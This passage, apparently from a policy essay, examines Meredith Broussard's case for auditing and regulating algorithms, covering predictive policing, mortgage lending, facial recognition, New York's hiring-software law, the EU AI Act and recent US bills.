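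PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, called the data incomplete and erroneous but did not dispute that the prediction reports were authentic. It said the software followed reported crime. That is a serious reply, because an accurate forecast would also predict more crime in places that have more. But reported crime is skewed, since federal surveys find that white victims of violent crime are less likely than Black or Latino victims to go to the police. The company also had reason to expect a disparity, because in 2018 a team that included one of its founders calculated that the software would have subjected Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The team found an adjustment that narrowed the gap but made the predictions somewhat less accurate, and the company did not adopt it.

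Evidence that the predictions led to more arrests is weak. Eleven departments gave The Markup arrest records, and arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) later tested accuracy by checking 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type during the right shift. Most were bound to miss, because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never reported more than 22 crimes in a day. A low hit rate also doesn't show that people would have done better. The inspector general cites a field experiment in Los Angeles in which crime was almost twice as likely in places the algorithm chose as in places police analysts chose. But Plainfield's police said they never used the predictions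 to direct patrols, so the city got little for its $20,500 first-year fee.

The journalists got their data through a security lapse. They also filed more than 100 public records requests to find out what police did with the predictions, and most agencies refused to give them anything.

### Mortgages

Broussard also cites an external audit by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, for the claim that Black and Latino borrowers pay an extra $765 million a year for mortgages. She warns that algorithmic lenders could make the racial wealth gap insurmountable if they continue this pattern.

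The published version of the study, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), gives a lower estimate of the extra cost, more than $450 million a year, after comparing borrowers who posed the same risk. On loans packaged by government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae, racial gaps in interest rates were similar at FinTech lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, and other lenders. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the FinTech lenders' gaps were smaller for mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. So the existing disparity persisted under algorithmic lending but was smaller in some cases, which makes the study poor evidence for preferring a traditional loan officer.

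Other economists doubt that there is a gap in the full price. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) also found racial gaps in interest rates, but differences in discount points offset them. Points are fees a borrower can pay upfront for a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo found that lenders offered everyone the same trade between points and rates, though other researchers argue that minority borrowers get worse offers. An auditor who saw only interest rates could not test either claim.

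Broussard says that Black and Latino applicants also face more refusals. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential application data and found that measurable risk factors explained most of that gap. Risk factors missing from their data explained at least part of the remaining one to two percentage points. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt, so automated systems that ignored race approved them less often. O'Neil's question about acceptable reasons applies to these credit scores. A regulator who accepts them as a fair reason will find little discrimination by lenders in these data, but one who thinks they record earlier discrimination will find structural bias.

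### Audits as cover

A weak audit can be worse than none, because it lets a company claim credit for good behaviour. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing". One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to American regulators. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, but during the period it covered, courts were ruling against Google in cases indicating that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

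Facebook's 2020 civil rights audit had a different weakness. The auditors were independent and their 89-page report was harsh, but nothing obliged the company to act on it. Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of Change, called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle". Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, said the company would not make every change the auditors asked for.

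Standards would help with the first kind of failure. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reports no consensus on how to perform an audit, so auditors have to work out their own methods. Broussard notes that they don't even have a standard form of report. If audits had a standard scope, Pymetrics could not have left out the question of whether its games measure anything useful. Broussard belongs to a panel on global standards for AI auditing at the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organisation.

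AI Now's objection would apply even if audits had good standards. Audits require companies to document and evaluate what they do, but they don't forbid anything, so a large company can treat them as a business expense. AI Now would put more weight on firm legal limits. It also points out that the industry supplies many of the tools, including IBM's AI Fairness 360. It argues that audits leave the main burden of accountability with the people who have the fewest resources. The ACLU's answer to ShotSpotter supports that argument, since even a large national organisation could not afford the review.

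Broussard concedes much of this. She writes that auditing is "not a silver bullet" and that it needs money, time and the power to compel disclosure. She insists that people must be able to reject a system that doesn't work, a lesson she draws from New York City's failed algorithm task force. She considers it essential to include members of the affected community, because otherwise auditors can't judge whether harm has occurred. But taking part is work, and it can achieve little when the company keeps the final decision. Facebook's auditors wrote that many civil rights advocates were disheartened and angry after years of pressing the company to change.

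O'Neil also sees limits to auditing. AI Now reports that she said in 2021 she would never take on an audit of Facebook, because its harms were too diffuse. She discussed where auditing risks creating a false sense of security in a 2026 episode of the Scaling Laws podcast, *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill*, according to the episode notes. AI Now is more favorable toward inspections in which a regulator has a narrow question and a clear legal standard, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithms. That approach suits a hiring screen much better than a social network, because a hiring screen makes one kind of decision about people an auditor can count, and employment law already sets some rules for how it may treat them.

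## What rules does Broussard want for high-risk uses of AI, and have such rules worked?

Broussard wants the law to classify AI by how people use it, and to require registration and regular audits for high-risk uses. She explained her plan to a House Financial Services Committee task force on AI on October 13, 2021. In her written testimony, she said that the methods and software for better oversight already existed, and that "the missing link is the policy mandate".

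### The plan she gave Congress

Broussard first argued that a company's software can discriminate by race even if the company doesn't collect data on race. Insurers deny this, she testified, but American neighbourhoods are so segregated that a price based on ZIP code is partly based on race. She gave another example from the pandemic, when the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams and used an algorithm to assign grades. The algorithm took into account each school's past performance, so a strong student at a poor school could lose marks because earlier students there had done badly.

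Under her plan, each company would adopt an ethics framework, a set of internal rules for its use of AI and data. Audits would check that the company followed the framework, and existing regulatory agencies would monitor the audits through their ordinary compliance work. She also wanted regulators to be trained to spot bias and firms to be rewarded for refusing to use discriminatory systems.

Broussard was most enthusiastic about regulatory sandboxes. In her version, a company tests its algorithm for bias in a protected environment, then changes the code and retests until the results meet an acceptable threshold. An insurer could find out whether its use of ZIP codes penalises Black customers, and have time to fix the problem. Regulators could see that the company was testing and repairing its algorithm without seeing its trade secrets. Broussard had a stake in the idea, and disclosed that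 she was developing a prototype with the auditing firm ORCAA.

A company that keeps retaking the same test may produce an algorithm that passes it but still fails on new customers. A regulator could guard against this by withholding some data for a final check. Somebody also has to set the threshold, and Broussard didn't say in her testimony who would do so or how. Bill Foster, the task force's chairman, told her he was fascinated to learn which of the 21 definitions of fairness she would advocate.

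*Beyond I, Robot* (2022), a House Committee on Financial Services transcript, shows broad support for checking AI but much less agreement about whether to make checks compulsory. Ayanna Pressley, a Democrat, said frequent independent audits were critical. Meg King of the Wilson Center, a think tank, liked the sandbox idea because the code behind some systems changes too often for records alone to be much help. She also said companies had little incentive to build ethics into development when a rival might reach the market first, which is a good argument for a mandate. Aaron Cooper, who represented the business software industry, agreed that discrimination by an AI system should be as illegal as discrimination by a person, but he preferred flexible risk assessments to one set of rules for every system.

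Anthony Gonzalez, the senior Republican, warned that heavy regulation could discourage useful technology and protect big companies from start-ups. Foster asked whether Congress might hold software to a stricter standard than people, since nobody requires a bank officer to have friends of different races. He cited reports that financial technology apps had done better than human-run banks at getting pandemic relief loans to minority customers. Stricter standards are reasonable for software that makes far more decisions than any one bank officer. But before banning a flawed system, a regulator should check how well the people who would replace it perform.

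Sean Casten, a Democrat who used to run a utility, made the best technical objection. He had built an algorithm that predicted the company's revenue very well, but he had no idea how it worked. He doubted that anyone could audit a neural network with a practically infinite number of inputs. In the cases Broussard described, auditors may not need to understand the network, because they can compare the loans or grades it gives to different groups. That works only when they know which harm to measure. A test for racial bias would miss Casten's own example, an investment fund whose software detects a coming human rights abuse and bets against the affected businesses without anyone realising what it has found.

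### Same technology, different use

Broussard would decide which systems to regulate by looking at the user and the context. For example, she considers it reasonable for a transport department to use an automated licence plate reader at a toll booth and store the data for a short time, but unreasonable for police to use one for dragnet surveillance and keep the data indefinitely. When she spoke at the hearing, she softened both judgments to "might be".

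She divides facial recognition the same way. Unlocking a phone is a low-risk use, partly because the owner can type a PIN if the camera fails. Police use of it on live surveillance video is high-risk.

Facial recognition software is also more likely to produce a false match in a police search than on a phone, even if it is equally accurate in both, because the search makes many more comparisons. Suppose a program wrongly matches two people once in a million comparisons. A phone compares the face in front of it with one stored face, so a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it. A police search that compares one suspect with 10 million photographs would produce about ten false matches, and each could lead officers to an innocent person.

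The toll booth is harder to classify than it looks because police may later obtain the toll records, so Broussard's condition that the operator store the data only briefly is essential. If a law classified toll collection as low-risk and set no limits on storage or sharing, police could avoid the law's restrictions by obtaining those records.

### Facial recognition and the arrest of Robert Williams

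In policing, Broussard goes beyond audits and opposes facial recognition altogether. Her reasons concern the police as much as the software. She told MIT Technology Review that police are no better at using technology than anybody else, and that more of it does not help Black, brown and poorer neighbourhoods that are already overpoliced. She drew on Charlton McIlwain's book *Black Software*, which describes how IBM in the 1960s looked for social problems that it could sell computers to solve. She said she would see the matter differently in a society with well-funded schools, social equity and police trained in both computing and sociology.

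The interviewer raised the argument that bans discourage efforts to make facial recognition fairer and more accurate. Broussard replied that she understood why people who wanted to use it would be discouraged, which doesn't really answer the argument. A better answer is that developers would still have reasons to improve the technology, because they have plenty of other customers, including phone makers and border agencies.

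Facial recognition has become very accurate under favourable conditions. In continuing tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best algorithms miss the right person in well under 1 percent of searches of a database of 12 million mugshots. Broussard cites the institute's 2019 study for racial gaps in false matches, but the study also found some search algorithms with no detectable gap. Her statement to Congress that the technology consistently misidentifies people with darker skin is therefore too sweeping for the best current products. However, mugshots are much better photographs than typical frames from a shop's security camera.

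In 2018, someone stole watches from a shop, and a facial recognition search wrongly matched a video frame of the thief to an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man. Detroit police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and she picked Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Broussard uses his case in *More than a Glitch* to show what a false match can do to a person.

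Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union and settled with the city in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. Detroit police now need independent evidence before they arrest anyone identified by facial recognition or by a photo line-up that directly follows it. The city also agreed to train officers and review earlier cases in which police used the technology to obtain arrest warrants.

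A search program picks out people who look like the suspect, so a witness who then chooses one of them from a line-up adds little independent evidence. Better software can make this problem worse, because the more closely the wrong man resembles the thief, the more convincing the line-up will seem. The rule about line-ups addresses this problem. The settlement falls between Broussard's ban and leaving police to use their judgment, and it would probably have prevented this arrest if officers had followed it.

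### New York tries twice

New York City has tried two versions of mandatory scrutiny for algorithms. In 2018 it created a task force to recommend how to oversee the algorithms city agencies used. An early draft of the law would have made agencies publish source code, but the version that passed gave the task force no power to demand information. The city never gave members a full list of its automated systems, and their 2019 report offered mostly general advice. Broussard concludes that overseers need money, time and the power to compel disclosure.

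The second attempt, Local Law 144, put a duty on employers who use software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city began to enforce it in July 2023. An employer must get an independent bias audit no more than a year before using the tool, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The law does not require audits for bias by age or disability.

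The law also doesn't set a passing score. The hypothetical hiring screen in the previous section, which selected half of group A and a quarter of group B, would have a ratio of 0.5. Its owner would have to publish that number but could keep using the screen unless someone won a case under ordinary discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use such software and others may have decided that theirs doesn't "substantially assist" anyone. Outsiders can't tell these cases from violations, which is the problem the title refers to.

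The New York State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, found that the city had done little to look for violations of the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters of the calls about hiring software never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

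A complaint system suits this problem badly because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. This time the city could fine employers, a power the task force never had, but it still enforced the law poorly. Broussard's list of what overseers need should therefore also include a duty to look for violations and a definition of covered software that employers can't easily interpret to exclude their own.

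### The law in late 2026

Broussard recommended that the United States copy the European Union's approach, which was then a proposal and became law in 2024 as the AI Act. The Act treats a system as high-risk mainly if it is a safety component of a regulated product or is used for a listed purpose such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. Developers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. They must also register many of these systems, as she wanted. But for most of the listed uses they can assess their own compliance, which is much weaker than an independent audit.

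The Act is stricter on live facial recognition than the plan Broussard gave Congress, which would have registered and audited police systems. The Act prohibits police from using the technology in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or stopping a terrorist attack.

The main high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act have not yet taken effect. Lawmakers amended the Act in May 2026 to delay them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The duties for listed uses now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the high-risk standards by October 2026. Each member state should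 have at least one regulatory sandbox running by August 2027.

The delay has not satisfied people who think the Act requires too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only gained more time. Nobody has had to follow the high-risk rules yet, so it is too early to say whether either side is right about them.

Colorado was early among US states to follow, passing an AI law in 2024, but the law never came into force. The state replaced it on May 14, 2026 with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) explains that the new law covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. Organisations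 must tell people when they use such software. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation must also explain the software's role, and the person can ask how to correct inaccurate data.

Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that a bank must show a rejected borrower all the data the AI used. That would help someone whose file contains a mistake. It would do much less about structural bias, because a borrower can't correct a score or a prediction, and a ZIP code can be correct and still stand in for race. One person's file also can't reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants.

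The state may enforce the law lightly at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the state's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties apply. New York's experience suggests that a law that starts slowly needs a firm date for inspections to begin.

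Congress has not passed the comprehensive law Broussard asked for, and recent federal drafts focus more on powerful models than on their uses. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal from June 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from targeting model development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that goes further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that lawmakers were more willing than before to regulate AI development, though they may not act quickly.

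In 2021, Broussard suggested that agencies use the powers they already have in the meantime. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can subpoena documents from AI companies as it can from other businesses. New York's task force lacked this power to compel disclosure. But a subpoena comes after the event and doesn't set requirements for a company to meet before releasing a model.

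### General-purpose AI

The largest gap in Broussard's plan concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities. She told Congress that there was no need to prepare for it because it was "imaginary". She said that existing AI was narrow and that talk of a robot apocalypse was a deliberate distraction from present harms. In her 2025 thesis, she still describes AI as "not an existential threat, merely another technology".

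The thesis is critical of generative AI and cites as evidence a test from October 2024, in which Broussard asked Google's NotebookLM to summarise her first book. She had written about kindergarten pupils who count the pockets in their classroom, but the program wrote that they collected pocket money. She explained that the model had replaced her unusual phrase with a common one, and concluded that such models produce "mediocrity, not excellence". The mistake was real, but one product's summaries are weak evidence for a judgement of the whole technology, and that judgement holds up poorly today.

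In July 2025, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack the computer networks of about 30 organisations. They broke into a few of them, and Claude carried out most of the operation. Whether or not these abilities amount to general intelligence, they are too broad to be called "narrow".

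The attacks show a limit of regulation by use, because spies won't register what they do with a model, though they don't show that AI threatens human survival. A model that can break into networks can also do so before it goes on sale, when thieves could steal it or the developer could lose control of it during a test. An inspector with a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, would have no reason to visit the laboratory at that stage.

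A defender of Broussard could reply that training and testing are themselves uses, with a known user and a context that can be dangerous. Testing a model's hacking skills in a laboratory would then count as a high-risk use, as scanning a crowd does when the police do it. This reply is inferred from her principle; she doesn't make it in the testimony or the thesis. It would fill part of the gap, but regulators would have to judge a model by what it can do as well as by what its owner intends, which is close to preparing for the kind of AI she told Congress to ignore.

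The EU added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models to its AI Act after the original proposal, and they have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether a customer uses the model to screen job applicants or to write poems. However, the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover a laboratory accident.
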